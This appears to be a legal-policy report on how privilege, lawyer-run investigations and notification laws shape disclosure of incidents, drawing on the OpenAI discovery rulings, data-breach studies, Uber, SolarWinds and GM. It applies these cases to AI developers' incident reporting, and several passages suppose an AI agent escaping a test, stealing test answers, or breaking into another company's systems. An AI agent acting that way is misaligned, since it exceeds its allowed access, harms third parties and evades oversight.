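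Favro writes in *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information* that some of the messages concerned "model safety and training". In them, employees considered not following legal advice and asked whether the lawyers had answered a question, but did not say what the advice or the question was. Judge Wang held that privilege did not cover such messages because they revealed no legal advice. A plaintiff might find a message about ignoring the lawyers more useful than the advice itself. The judge did protect messages in which counsel had set out legal concerns about model safety.

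OpenAI had also created a Slack channel for legal advice on copyright, at its general counsel's direction. Wang assessed the messages one at a time and found that several neither asked for nor gave legal advice. In another conversation, about deleting pirated books from the online library Library Genesis, counsel's only contribution was to rename the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear". Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025) quotes Wang's finding that most of the messages were "plainly devoid of any request for legal advice". Adding the general counsel to the engineers' channel after an incident would likewise do little to protect what the engineers write.

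The ruling closest to privileged red-teaming concerned a spreadsheet in which OpenAI employees and lawyers recorded prompts and the models' answers. They did this after in-house counsel told staff to work together on keeping the company's products within copyright law. OpenAI argued that the spreadsheet contained requests for legal advice, but it had no privilege label and no comments from counsel, only two entries suggesting that someone contact in-house counsel. Wang treated it as a business document. The ruling suggests that a lawyer's instruction to start testing is not enough to protect the results, though Eichen and colleagues' precautions might have changed the outcome.

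### How publishing a report can waive protection

A company cannot reveal the helpful part of a privileged communication and withhold the rest. OpenAI came close to losing its privilege on this ground in the same litigation. In March 2024 its outside counsel told the plaintiffs that the company had deleted two datasets of pirated books in 2022 "due to their non-use". OpenAI later claimed privilege over the reasons for the deletion, tried to withdraw the statement, and finally said that all its reasons were privileged. In November 2025 Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived privilege over its communications about those reasons.

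At a January hearing, District Judge Sidney Stein said of OpenAI's shifting position that "it's not a good look", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). But three weeks later, Stein's opinion in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026) set the waiver ruling aside, finding that OpenAI had not waived anything by giving its explanation about non-use because the explanation had not revealed any advice from a lawyer. Stein cited the Sixth Circuit's statement in FirstEnergy that disclosing non-privileged material never waives attorney-client privilege.

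By this reasoning, a developer can publish what its agent did, when staff noticed and what they changed, and still keep its lawyers' files privileged. A lawyer who tells a client that any factual statement endangers privilege overstates the risk.

The risk of waiving privilege is greater when a company relies on its lawyers' advice. Stein explained that OpenAI could deny that it had deliberately broken the law without waiving privilege. But if it offered testimony that its employees had believed their actions were lawful, the plaintiffs would be entitled to see what the lawyers had told those employees. A developer could face the same problem if it argued in its defense that its lawyers had reviewed an incident and found no duty to report it.

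Publishing a summary of a protected report is also risky. American Medical Collection Agency, a debt collector, had a full investigative report on a data breach and a shorter forensic one. In 2023 a New Jersey court held that disclosing the shorter report had waived work-product protection for the full one, because it revealed the investigation's "goals, scope, methodology, and findings". FirstEnergy disclosed parts of its investigation in an agreement with prosecutors and in civil litigation, but the Sixth Circuit found no waiver because most of that information was not privileged and the rest tended to be bare conclusions.

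The difference seems to be how much a company reveals about the investigation itself. One sentence saying that investigators found no access to customer data is safer than 20 pages on how they looked. But readers need those pages to judge whether the sentence is reliable. A developer can reduce the problem by writing its public account from engineering records rather than from the lawyers' report. Morrison Foerster similarly warns that separate reports must not summarize or paraphrase protected material.

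Under Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a company that deliberately gives privileged material to a federal agency may also lose protection for undisclosed material on the same subject. A federal court can issue an order limiting the waiver, but the company may have to litigate to get that order.

Work product is easier to share, without losing its protection, with outsiders who are not adversaries. The Sixth Circuit held that FirstEnergy had not waived work-product protection by giving documents to its auditor, which had a professional duty of confidentiality. A developer could argue the same about a safety evaluator that has promised confidentiality, but the argument is much weaker if the evaluator intends to publish its findings.

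### Material written with a chatbot

People at a developer may ask an AI model about an incident's legal consequences before they ask a lawyer. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) considered this kind of conversation in a criminal case. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on possible defences. His lawyers had not suggested using Claude, though he later shared the results with them. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges.

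Judge Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose them to others, including regulators. Sending the documents to a lawyer afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff left open whether a chatbot could count as a lawyer's agent if the lawyer had told the client to use it.

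Other judges have been more protective of work product. Arnold & Porter's *Artificial Intelligence, Privilege, and Work Product* (2026) describes Michigan and Colorado decisions that protected material people without lawyers had prepared using AI. The Michigan court reasoned that chatbots are "tools, not persons", so using one does not amount to showing the material to an adversary. Courts had not yet decided whether an employee waives privilege by entering a lawyer's advice into a business version of a chatbot whose contract provides for confidentiality.

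A developer running its own model on its own servers has a better argument on confidentiality than Heppner did, because no outside company receives the conversation. The model is still not a lawyer, though, so if counsel wants AI to help analyse an incident, it is safer for counsel to direct the work. The transcripts of the agent that caused the incident are a different case, because they record an ordinary test and existed before any lawyer asked for them.

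### Frank advice and discoverable facts

The main argument for privilege is that people will speak frankly to lawyers only if the conversation stays confidential. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in *Upjohn* (1981), when it protected employees' answers to lawyers investigating possibly illegal payments. The Sixth Circuit repeated it in *FirstEnergy*, warning that the district judge's order would discourage companies from talking openly with lawyers about their wrongdoing.

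The argument has some force after an AI incident. An engineer who suspects that a shortcut caused an escape may tell a lawyer but not write it in a report that a jury could read. Without privilege, some companies might investigate less thoroughly. But the Sixth Circuit based its warning on precedent and the concerns of more than 40 outside lawyers, scholars and organisations, not on evidence of how employees behave. The privilege also belongs to the company, which can later give the engineer's words to prosecutors. Morrison Foerster lists France, Italy and Sweden among the countries where, with some exceptions, conversations with in-house counsel are not privileged.

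Privilege does not apply if a client used a lawyer's help to further a crime or fraud. The copyright plaintiffs invoked this exception over OpenAI's deleted datasets, and both judges rejected the argument. Stein required probable cause to believe that the communication itself furthered the crime and was intended to facilitate or conceal it. Advice to stay silent about an incident that no law requires a company to report would not ordinarily meet that standard.

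Because privilege never covers facts, a plaintiff can question employees about a flaw even if the employees learned of it only from a privileged report. But the plaintiff has to know what to ask and reconstruct events without the investigators' timeline.

Companies also dispute which information is fact and which is legal advice. In July 2025 OpenAI's outside counsel told its associate general counsel, Michael Trinh, not to answer a question about non-privileged facts behind the deletion. Stein later called that instruction improper but did not treat it as a reason to remove the privilege. By then, more than a year had passed since the plaintiffs first questioned Trinh about the deletion. After a safety incident, the same rules would let a plaintiff establish when a developer learned of the incident and when it told the public, but not what its lawyers advised in between.

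## What has lawyer-led response done to data-breach disclosure?

After courts ordered Capital One and Rutter's to hand over their investigators' reports, many data-breach lawyers stopped asking for reports so that plaintiffs would have none to obtain. The main evidence of this change comes from interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues. Their interviewees also said that the breached company's engineers, its insurer and its regulators all learn less about what went wrong as a result. The interviews are weaker evidence that the change has made companies less secure.

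### The interviews

The researchers conducted 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each, which led to two papers. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a paper for the computer-security conference USENIX Security, lists the interviewees as 28 lawyers, 20 incident responders, 16 people from the insurance industry and five others, including regulators.

The first 29 interviews were mostly about insurance. The researchers used them to draft 12 general statements about how insurers choose, pay and monitor investigators, then presented these at an online workshop with 61 viewers and invited objections. Participants rejected one statement, that companies often replace their investigators midway through a case. The economics of insurance could not fully explain why lawyers ran so many investigations, so the team held 40 more interviews, 23 of them with breach lawyers. The lawyers indicated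 they would not join a workshop, so the researchers sent them a written summary for comment.

The team reached 70% of the law firms and 65% of the investigation firms that worked with more than two insurers, but did not track how many people declined to be interviewed. Both papers draw on the same interviews, so neither independently confirms the other.

### Unwritten reports and missing recommendations

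All 23 breach lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they did not always encourage a final written report. About half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at least 75% did not after it. An investigator said counsel asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

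Lawyers were more willing to commission a report if the company's security had been good, and less willing if it had been poor or a lawsuit was likely. One lawyer would ask for a full report only when the attackers had stolen no personal information, because there was then "no risk anyone's ever going to see it". The incidents that others could learn the most from are therefore the least likely to be documented in writing.

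Several lawyers particularly wanted to keep security recommendations out of writing. If investigators recommend nine repairs and the company makes three, the victims of the next breach can argue that one of the other six would have prevented it. Rule 407 would not help the company, because it protects only the repairs a company makes. Lawyers also worried that general security advice would make the whole investigation look like a business service, which would weaken the claim to privilege.

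Many of these lawyers thought it was enough to give the recommendations orally or summarise them in their own memo. Investigators and some other lawyers disagreed. One investigator said that a client who has to block 7,000 internet addresses needs the list in writing. Investigators also said that lawyers made mistakes when passing on technical advice, and that IT departments use written recommendations to get funding from senior management. Without a written record, employees who replace those who leave cannot check which repairs the company still has to make.

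Law firms have recommended running two investigations, as Target did, so that engineers can have their own report. The vast majority of the lawyers said this was not common practice. Target ran its second investigation because the payment card companies required one. A developer copying Target would have to pay for a second investigation that no outsider requires.

### Who gets to hear the findings

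Most of the lawyers limited strategic discussions to a small group of decision-makers at the client. The technical staff who knew the network best would often join a call, answer a question and then have to leave. The strictest firms required outside counsel to be included in every call and email between the investigators and the client. One investigator said that short-lived evidence could disappear while the team waited for a lawyer to pass on a request. Most lawyers made exceptions for routine technical matters, such as getting access to logs.

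Insurers often pay much of the cost of a breach response but almost never receive anything in writing. One of the largest US cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims, according to Woods and colleagues. An insurance broker said lawyers would show insurers slides but refuse to let them keep copies or take photographs. Most insurers accepted this because they would have to pay for any lawsuit the documents helped a plaintiff win. Some underwriters were frustrated because they could not learn which security measures worked.

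Regulators learned more when they had more power over the company. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that clients always complied with requests from the SEC because they had to deal with it on other matters. Many lawyers saw little point in complying with the FTC's requests because they thought it would either lack the staff to bring a case or punish the company however much it cooperated. A state insurance regulator could usually get answers by threatening to revoke a licence. Another regulator's office could normally arrange a phone call but rarely got a report, so the regulator had mostly stopped asking for one. If AI developers' lawyers behave similarly, an agency that can only request information will probably get a phone call rather than a report.

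### Why investigators follow the lawyers' preferences

Insurance helps explain how these practices became standard. A company with a cyber policy usually reports an attack to a hotline, which a law firm often runs. The firm then recommends investigators from the insurer's approved list. Woods and colleagues examined the lists of 24 insurers and found that four law firms held 38% of the relationships with insurers, although they made up 6% of the law firms listed. Investigation firms typically cut their prices by about 30% to get on a list.

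An investigator who annoys one of these law firms can lose a lot of future work. A prominent breach lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that "when we say jump," the investigators say "how high?" Some investigators avoided suggesting tests that the lawyers had not requested, so a lawyer can narrow an investigation without telling anyone to.

Premera and Capital One lost partly because their investigators already worked for them, but most of the lawyers were still content to give an existing firm a new contract. A new firm would have no failures of its own to investigate, but it would need to learn the network while the attack might still be going on.

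The largest AI developers may get different legal advice than companies that rely on these hotlines. Interviewees described "breach mills", law firms that handle thousands of incidents a year at low rates and follow the same protocol each time. Lawyers at larger, more expensive firms, some charging about $1,500 an hour, were more likely to consider whether a report would help with a particular regulator. A developer that can afford such lawyers might end up with better documentation of an incident, but its greater exposure to lawsuits is a reason to document less.

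### Do the interviews show cause and effect?

There is strong evidence that lawyers discourage written reports to keep them out of court. Lawyers said so themselves, often citing the Capital One ruling. Investigators described the same instructions even though they compete with lawyers for control of the work, so it is unlikely that both groups invented the practice.

It is much less certain whether lawyer-led response makes companies less secure. Woods and colleagues call its net impact "hard to evaluate" in their conference slides. Their study did not compare similar companies that did and did not receive written reports, and they doubted that their interviewees could isolate such an effect, partly because people don't like to blame their own profession. They suggested that future researchers measure how long companies take to contain an attack.

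The lawyers had reasonable replies to the criticism. Early theories about a breach are often wrong, and a false one in an email can mislead a jury. In one case, a chief executive concluded that the attackers got in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps later showed that the breach began before anyone compromised that machine. Lawyers complained that many security recommendations were boilerplate or advertisements for the investigator's other services. A workshop participant argued that firms that already work together under contracts and prices agreed in advance respond better in a crisis. Lawyers also know which notices the company must send.

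These replies justify careful drafting and some central control, but not the lack of a final report. By the end of an investigation, the investigators have tested their early theories, and a lawyer can remove the advertising. A better defence of having no report is that one might cause the client to lose a lawsuit. Avoiding that loss matters to the client, but it doesn't help the people whose data the attackers took.

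The fear of lawsuits may also be out of date. Insurers put lawyers in charge at a time when most claims involved stolen personal data, which often led to expensive litigation. Ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment, has since become the main source of claims, and the slides rate its litigation risk as low. Woods and colleagues suggest that insurers could start by asking for written findings from low-profile incidents that are unlikely to reach court.

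Later figures on public notices are consistent with the interviews. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* found that 70% of that year's breach notices gave no information about the attack, up from 65% in 2024 and 45% in 2023. In 2020, the year of the Capital One ruling, nearly every organisation clearly explained what happened.

The timing suggests that the ruling may have contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation. It concerned confidential reports, while notices are public from the start. A company could write a full report and still send its customers a vague notice. Lawyers may have become more cautious about public statements in general, and the mix of attacks and of companies sending notices may also have changed.

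Law firms have not abandoned the practice of hiring investigators through counsel. Greenberg Traurig's *Cyber Incident Response*, which draws on thousands of incidents, still advises companies to consider it. It also advises them to choose their lawyers and investigators before an incident, which should at least reduce the delay.

### What breach notification laws require

Notification laws limit how much lawyers can withhold. Every US state has a law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires companies to tell regulators, and a 2023 SEC rule requires publicly traded companies to tell investors about serious cyberattacks. These laws and rules each leave different decisions to the company and its lawyers.

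| | US state laws | GDPR | SEC rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | Usually discovering the breach, or determining that one occurred | Becoming "aware" of a personal data breach | Deciding that the incident is material |
| Deadline | Often "without unreasonable delay"; a set number of days in some states | 72 hours where feasible | Four business days |
| Who receives the notice | The people affected, and often the state attorney general | The data protection regulator, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | The public |
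| What it must contain | Varies; often the types of data taken and a general description of the breach | The nature of the breach, approximate numbers affected, likely consequences and remedies | The incident's nature, scope, timing and material impact |
| Main judgment left to the company | In many states, whether harm is likely | Whether the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | Whether investors would consider it important |

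Only 20 states set a deadline in days for telling consumers about a breach, according to *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a review by the advocacy group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. California is one of them, having enacted a 30-day limit in 2025. A company can take longer if it needs to work out the scope of the breach or if police ask it to wait. If a breach affects 500 or more Californians, the company must also tell the state attorney general within 15 days of telling consumers.

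The test of harm gives counsel more discretion over whether and when a company gives notice. According to the *US State Data Breach Notification Chart*, Alabama requires notice within 45 days, but only if the breach is reasonably likely to cause substantial harm. The 45 days normally run from the company's own determination that such harm is likely. A lawyer who asks investigators for another week of analysis before the company makes that determination may therefore be postponing the deadline as well as checking the facts. Alaska lets a company skip the notice if it investigates and finds no reasonable likelihood of harm, but the company must first tell the attorney general in writing, which makes a convenient finding harder to hide.

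Companies can comply with these laws without explaining much. California requires a general description of what happened, if the company can determine it. Massachusetts bars companies from describing the nature of the breach in the letter to residents, though they must describe it to state officials. A letter may therefore be vague because of the law in the recipient's state, and not only because the company's lawyers are cautious. But Massachusetts adopted its rule long before 2020, so the rule does not explain why letters have recently become less detailed.

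The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach starts when the company becomes aware of it. European regulators consider a company aware once it is reasonably certain that someone has compromised personal data. They allow a short investigation first, so the 72 hours need not run from the first alert. Counsel can argue about when the company became reasonably certain, but has less reason to wait for a complete account, because the company can send information in stages. A company that misses the deadline has to explain why.

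The GDPR also requires companies to keep an internal record of every personal data breach, including its effects and their response, even when the breach is too minor to report. Regulators can ask to see this record. Lawyers therefore cannot simply advise companies covered by the GDPR to write nothing down. One US lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues about dealing with such duties by preparing a separate document and keeping the privileged report out of it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to regulators only when the risk to people is high.

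The SEC's four-business-day deadline for disclosure starts when the company decides that an incident is material, which can be well after it discovers the attack. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Lawyers are heavily involved in the decision because it depends on case law as well as the facts. The company can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response, and the US Attorney General can delay publication for reasons of national security or public safety.

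The SEC's deadline led some companies to disclose more than they had to. In the first months, several filed under the new heading for material incidents before deciding whether their incident was material. A cautious lawyer recommends filing when a late filing could bring a penalty and an early one has little downside. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, the director of the SEC's corporation finance division, asked companies to put these voluntary disclosures under a different heading, so that investors could tell which incidents were material.

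These laws fit AI safety incidents badly. State laws and the GDPR cover personal data, so an agent that steals only the answers to a test would not normally trigger them. If the agent takes personal data from another company, that company usually has the main duty to notify, not the agent's developer. The SEC rule covers threats to the reporting company's own systems and information. If a developer's agent attacks someone else, the developer may therefore not have to report it under any of the three, which is why the newer AI reporting laws matter.

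### Do deadlines produce faster and fuller notices?

There is little evidence that fixed deadlines speed up breach notices. An analysis reposted in 2018 on BreachExchange, a security mailing list, found that companies generally notified people about as quickly whether or not the law set a deadline in days. In 11% of cases, they were slower under laws without one.

Deadlines may still have an effect. A company with customers in many states may send all its letters together, in time to meet the strictest state's deadline. Customers in states with vague laws then benefit too, and a comparison between states will not show this effect. The same analysis found that most companies gave priority to the states with fixed deadlines, so deadlines do seem to influence the order of work.

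Judges are also making the vague standards more specific. Yahng (2025), in *Avoiding the Siren Call*, describes courts that let lawsuits over late notices proceed solely because earlier courts had found a similar number of days unreasonable on its face. Such rulings give lawyers a rough deadline even in states whose laws don't set one. But counting days doesn't account for how difficult each investigation was.

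The share of breach notices with no information about the attack rose even as California and other states moved towards firmer deadlines. Short deadlines may contribute to this, because a company that has to write within days will know less than one that waits for months. Staged reporting under the GDPR handles this problem better than a single letter, provided companies file the later reports. However, those reports go to a regulator, and the public may never see them.

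*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) found no systematic evidence that the laws reduced breaches. All 50 states and the District of Columbia adopted them at different times between 2003 and 2018, so the study could compare changes in states that had a law with changes in states that did not yet have one. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) argues that a federal law that merely copied the states' basic requirements would probably add nothing. It judges notification laws by whether they help consumers limit the damage or push organisations to invest in security. A notification letter that doesn't explain the attack does little to help other companies prevent the next one, though it can still help a customer who needs to freeze a credit card.

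### Uber and the limits of concealment

Joe Sullivan's conviction shows how concealing a breach can become a crime. The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025) sets out the facts. In 2014 a hacker found a login key in publicly visible code on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work, and used it to download data about tens of thousands of Uber drivers. The FTC began investigating. Uber hired Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as chief security officer in 2015 and also made him a deputy general counsel in August 2016. He testified to the FTC about how Uber encrypted its data.

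In October 2016 hackers broke into Uber's systems by almost the same method. They took the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers and the personal details of 57 million customers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. Some of the data was unencrypted. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which Sullivan helped to draft. The agreement described the break-in as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws.

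Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the breach. Sullivan did not tell Uber's general counsel either, though he told other employees that he had. He also approved new statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted. When Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach that November, more than a year after it happened. The FTC then withdrew its acceptance of a settlement with Uber and prepared a new one with additional reporting duties.

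In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision (knowing about a felony and concealing it). He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to Business Law Today's *Current Month (March 2025)* (2025). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026, according to its *Order List* (2026).

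Sullivan had argued that withholding information is obstruction only if the person has a duty to disclose it. The Ninth Circuit did not decide that question, because Uber had conceded that it owed the FTC the information and the court was sure that any jury convicting Sullivan would also have found that he caused Uber to withhold it. The case therefore does not show that silence alone is obstruction, but during an official investigation, a decision to say nothing about a new incident can lead to criminal charges, including against the individual who makes it.

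The court also rejected the argument that the non-disclosure agreement had made the hackers' access lawful, because Uber could not authorise the break-in after it had happened. By the same reasoning, a developer whose agent breaks into another company could not make the access lawful by paying the victim and calling it research. A misprision charge would still be difficult to bring, because somebody must have committed a felony, and the main US computer-crime law generally requires intentional access. A developer that had no idea its agent would attack anyone probably lacks that intent.

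Uber is a poor example of the routine that Schwarcz and colleagues describe. Sullivan had a legal title, but he kept Uber's general counsel out of the matter. Breach lawyers who limit reports and edit notices are usually trying to stay within the law, and most of what they do is legal. Uber would probably have fared better if its general counsel had known about the breach, since an ordinary lawyer would have seen the danger of misleading the FTC during an investigation.

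### SolarWinds and the limits of minimising

A company can also face regulatory action for understating an incident it discloses. In 2020 hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. Thousands of organisations installed the updates. In October 2024 the SEC announced settlements with four technology companies over how they had described the effects on their own systems.

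- Unisys described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk, although it knew that hackers had broken in twice and taken gigabytes of data. It paid $4 million, which also covered weaknesses in its procedures for deciding what to disclose.
- Avaya wrote that the hackers had accessed a "limited number" of emails. It knew that they had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage. It paid $1 million.
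- Check Point knew about the intrusion but described its cyber risks in generic terms. It paid $995,000.
- Mimecast disclosed the attack but left out what kind of code the hackers had taken and how many encrypted credentials they had accessed. It paid $990,000.

Avaya's statement that hackers had reached "a limited number of emails" is the most useful warning for a lawyer editing an incident report. It may have been accurate, but a reader would assume the hackers had reached nothing else. Unisys made a different mistake by describing something that had already happened as something that might happen. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it told investors that its agents could one day escape a test after one had already done so.

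The penalties were small. Unisys paid roughly 0.2% of its annual revenue of about $2 billion. The companies neither admitted nor denied the findings, which no judge ruled on. Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented, arguing that the agency was using hindsight to punish companies for leaving out immaterial details.

The SEC had less success in court. In 2023 it sued SolarWinds itself and the company's security chief, Timothy Brown. A federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case in July 2024, including the claims about how SolarWinds had announced the attack, which the judge found relied on hindsight. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. A lawyer advising a company today could reasonably conclude that a cautious first announcement, made while the facts are still emerging, is fairly safe. It is riskier to repeat the same mild wording in later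 filings, after investigators have established that the damage was worse.

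## What do product recalls and the Cruise robotaxi crash show about delay?

Delay is more dangerous under recall laws than under breach laws, because people may be hurt while a company decides whether to report. Recall laws set short deadlines, but companies and their lawyers have some control over when the deadlines start. Law firms investigated reporting delays at General Motors (GM) and its driverless-taxi subsidiary Cruise, and both companies published the results.

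### Two duties to report

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act covers most household products. A company that makes, imports or sells one must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If the evidence is unclear, the company can investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days.

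The company can deny in its report that the product is defective. This makes it easier for a lawyer to recommend reporting early, because a plaintiff who later obtains the report will also find the denial.

Customers may not hear about the report for some time. Under section 6(b) of the same act, the commission must generally give a manufacturer 15 days' notice before releasing information that identifies it, and must take reasonable steps to ensure the information is accurate and fair. A stricter rule covers section 15(b) reports, which the commission generally cannot release unless it has filed a formal complaint, accepted a settlement that fixes the problem, obtained the company's consent, or found that public safety requires disclosure. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to report, but customers may keep using the product while the company and the commission negotiate.

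Under the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Consent Order* (2014) with GM, a manufacturer that learns of a defect must notify the agency within five working days of deciding in good faith that the defect affects safety. The deadline therefore depends on when the company makes its own decision, as it does under the breach rules that depend on a finding of harm or materiality. If a committee postpones its meeting or asks for another test, the five days don't begin.

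A federal court held in 1983 that a manufacturer must report a safety defect once it should have concluded that the defect exists, even if it hasn't yet done so. But to enforce that, NHTSA has to reconstruct what the company knew, usually long after the delay.

Vehicle makers also have less freedom to deny a defect. Their recall letters must tell owners that the company has decided a safety defect exists, and cannot suggest otherwise. Even a company willing to repair its cars has a reason to delay that decision if it fears how a jury would interpret the statement.

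### The General Motors ignition switch

GM began recalling small cars in February 2014 because their ignition switches turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump could move the switch out of the "run" position, which cut the engine and could stop the airbags from inflating. Test drivers had reported sudden shutdowns as early as 1999, and customers were complaining about the Chevrolet Cobalt by 2004. The first recall covered 619,122 cars, and two extensions brought the total to 2.19 million within seven weeks.

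GM's board hired Anton Valukas, chairman of the law firm Jenner & Block, to explain the delay. In *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, Valukas (2014) traced it first to a mistake by engineers, who failed to see between 2004 and 2006 that a switch that cut the engine could also disable the airbags. According to the ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?*, they treated the stalling as a matter of "customer convenience", and so weighed the cost of a repair as they would for any minor annoyance. They rejected several fixes because there was "no acceptable business case".

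In 2006 GM fitted a better switch but kept the old part number. Anyone comparing older and newer cars would have assumed they had the same switch, which made the cause much harder to find.

### Words to avoid and notes not taken

GM was careful about its wording even in those early years. In February 2005 it sent dealers, but not consumers, a notice that mentioned a potential "stall" and suggested that drivers remove nonessential items from their key chains. A later bulletin to dealers left out "stall" because GM considered it a "hot" word, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

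By January 2008 GM was teaching engineers which words to avoid. NHTSA attached the training slides to its order. The list included "deathtrap", "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus", but also "safety", "defect", "problem" and "serious". The slides offered replacements:

| Instead of | Engineers should write |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition or matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
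| Defect | Does not perform to design |
| Good or bad | Above, below or exceeds specification |

Some of this advice was sound. The slides listed as helpful a driver's comment that the wipers ran for three or four seconds and then quit for several minutes, which is more useful to an engineer than "dangerous". But they also listed "This is a safety and security issue" as an unhelpful comment. A company has to report a defect when it decides that the defect affects safety, so employees who avoid the words "defect" and "safety" are less likely to prompt that decision, and leave less evidence that anyone made it.

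The slides show a concern with litigation, though they do not name a lawyer as their author. They reproduce a DaimlerChrysler memo that plaintiffs had used at a trial and include a warning that others could take employees' words out of context. The slides cannot have caused the engineers' original mistake, which came earlier, but they may have made it harder for colleagues to notice and correct it.

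Some employees told Valukas that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. The investigators never found an instruction not to take notes. Lawyers may have given one orally, or employees may have inferred it from the company's general caution. Either way, later investigators had no record of what people said at those meetings.

### What GM's lawyers learned from settling claims

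GM's in-house lawyers saw the crashes one claim at a time. They sat on the committees that approved settlements, according to the in-house counsel journal ACC Docket, so they were well placed to notice that airbags kept failing in the same models. Valukas (2014) testified to the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that people inside GM knew of a pattern by 2011. Outside counsel had also warned that juries might award punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that the in-house lawyers failed to heed those warnings.

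One in-house lawyer suggested a recall. Nobody told the general counsel, and according to FindLaw, colleagues replied that they had told engineering, which was looking into it.

The cause emerged from a lawsuit by the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a Cobalt in 2010. Their investigator took two switches apart and compared them, which GM had not done in years of inquiries. The family's lawyer confronted a GM engineer with the difference in April 2013. GM settled the case that autumn and recalled the cars the following February.

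Outside counsel's warning about punitive damages was good advice because it gave GM a strong reason to repair its product. GM's in-house lawyers failed by using the warning to value claims without pressing for a recall. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, raises the question of whether they confused the litigator's job with the corporate adviser's. A litigator who settles a case on good terms has done well, but an adviser should also ask why similar cases keep arriving.

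ACC Docket is more sympathetic. In-house lawyers in the US do not personally review every document in every claim, and junior lawyers tend to use normal channels unless they are nearly certain. That is a reasonable excuse for junior lawyers but a weaker one for the managers who ran those channels.

### Deaths and penalties at GM

GM initially linked 13 deaths to its faulty ignition switch, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124. The fund applied its own test of causation, so the larger figure is not a court finding, but it shows how incomplete the first count was.

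GM admitted that it had missed the five-day deadline and paid NHTSA $35 million, then the legal maximum. It also had to pay $7,000 for each day it was late in fully answering the agency's questions. The order bars GM from using the lack of a precise cause or a repair as a reason to delay a recall meeting. It also requires GM to disavow, in its training, statements like those in the slides. Congress tripled the maximum to $105 million in 2015.

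GM dismissed 15 employees, including a senior product-liability lawyer, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). Valukas cleared the chief executive and the general counsel and found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) called the report "an elaborate whitewash". It objected that the investigators had set aside 2,004 death and injury claims that GM had reported to NHTSA, and had not interviewed anyone about why GM chose the weaker switch in 2001.

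Prosecutors also went further than Valukas. In September 2015 GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to NHTSA from the spring of 2012 until February 2014, and it forfeited $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement. Even if no one had planned a cover-up in 2005, for nearly two years GM withheld what some of its staff knew.

Every page of the Valukas report was labeled privileged, though GM had agreed to give NHTSA a full copy. In 2015 a federal judge let GM keep the underlying interview notes and memos confidential. That ruling counts against lawyers' warnings that publishing an investigation will expose every interview.

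### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had said after the robotaxi crash, and Cruise filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The investigators reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors. They did not interview the regulators, so the report mostly gives Cruise's side of disputed meetings.

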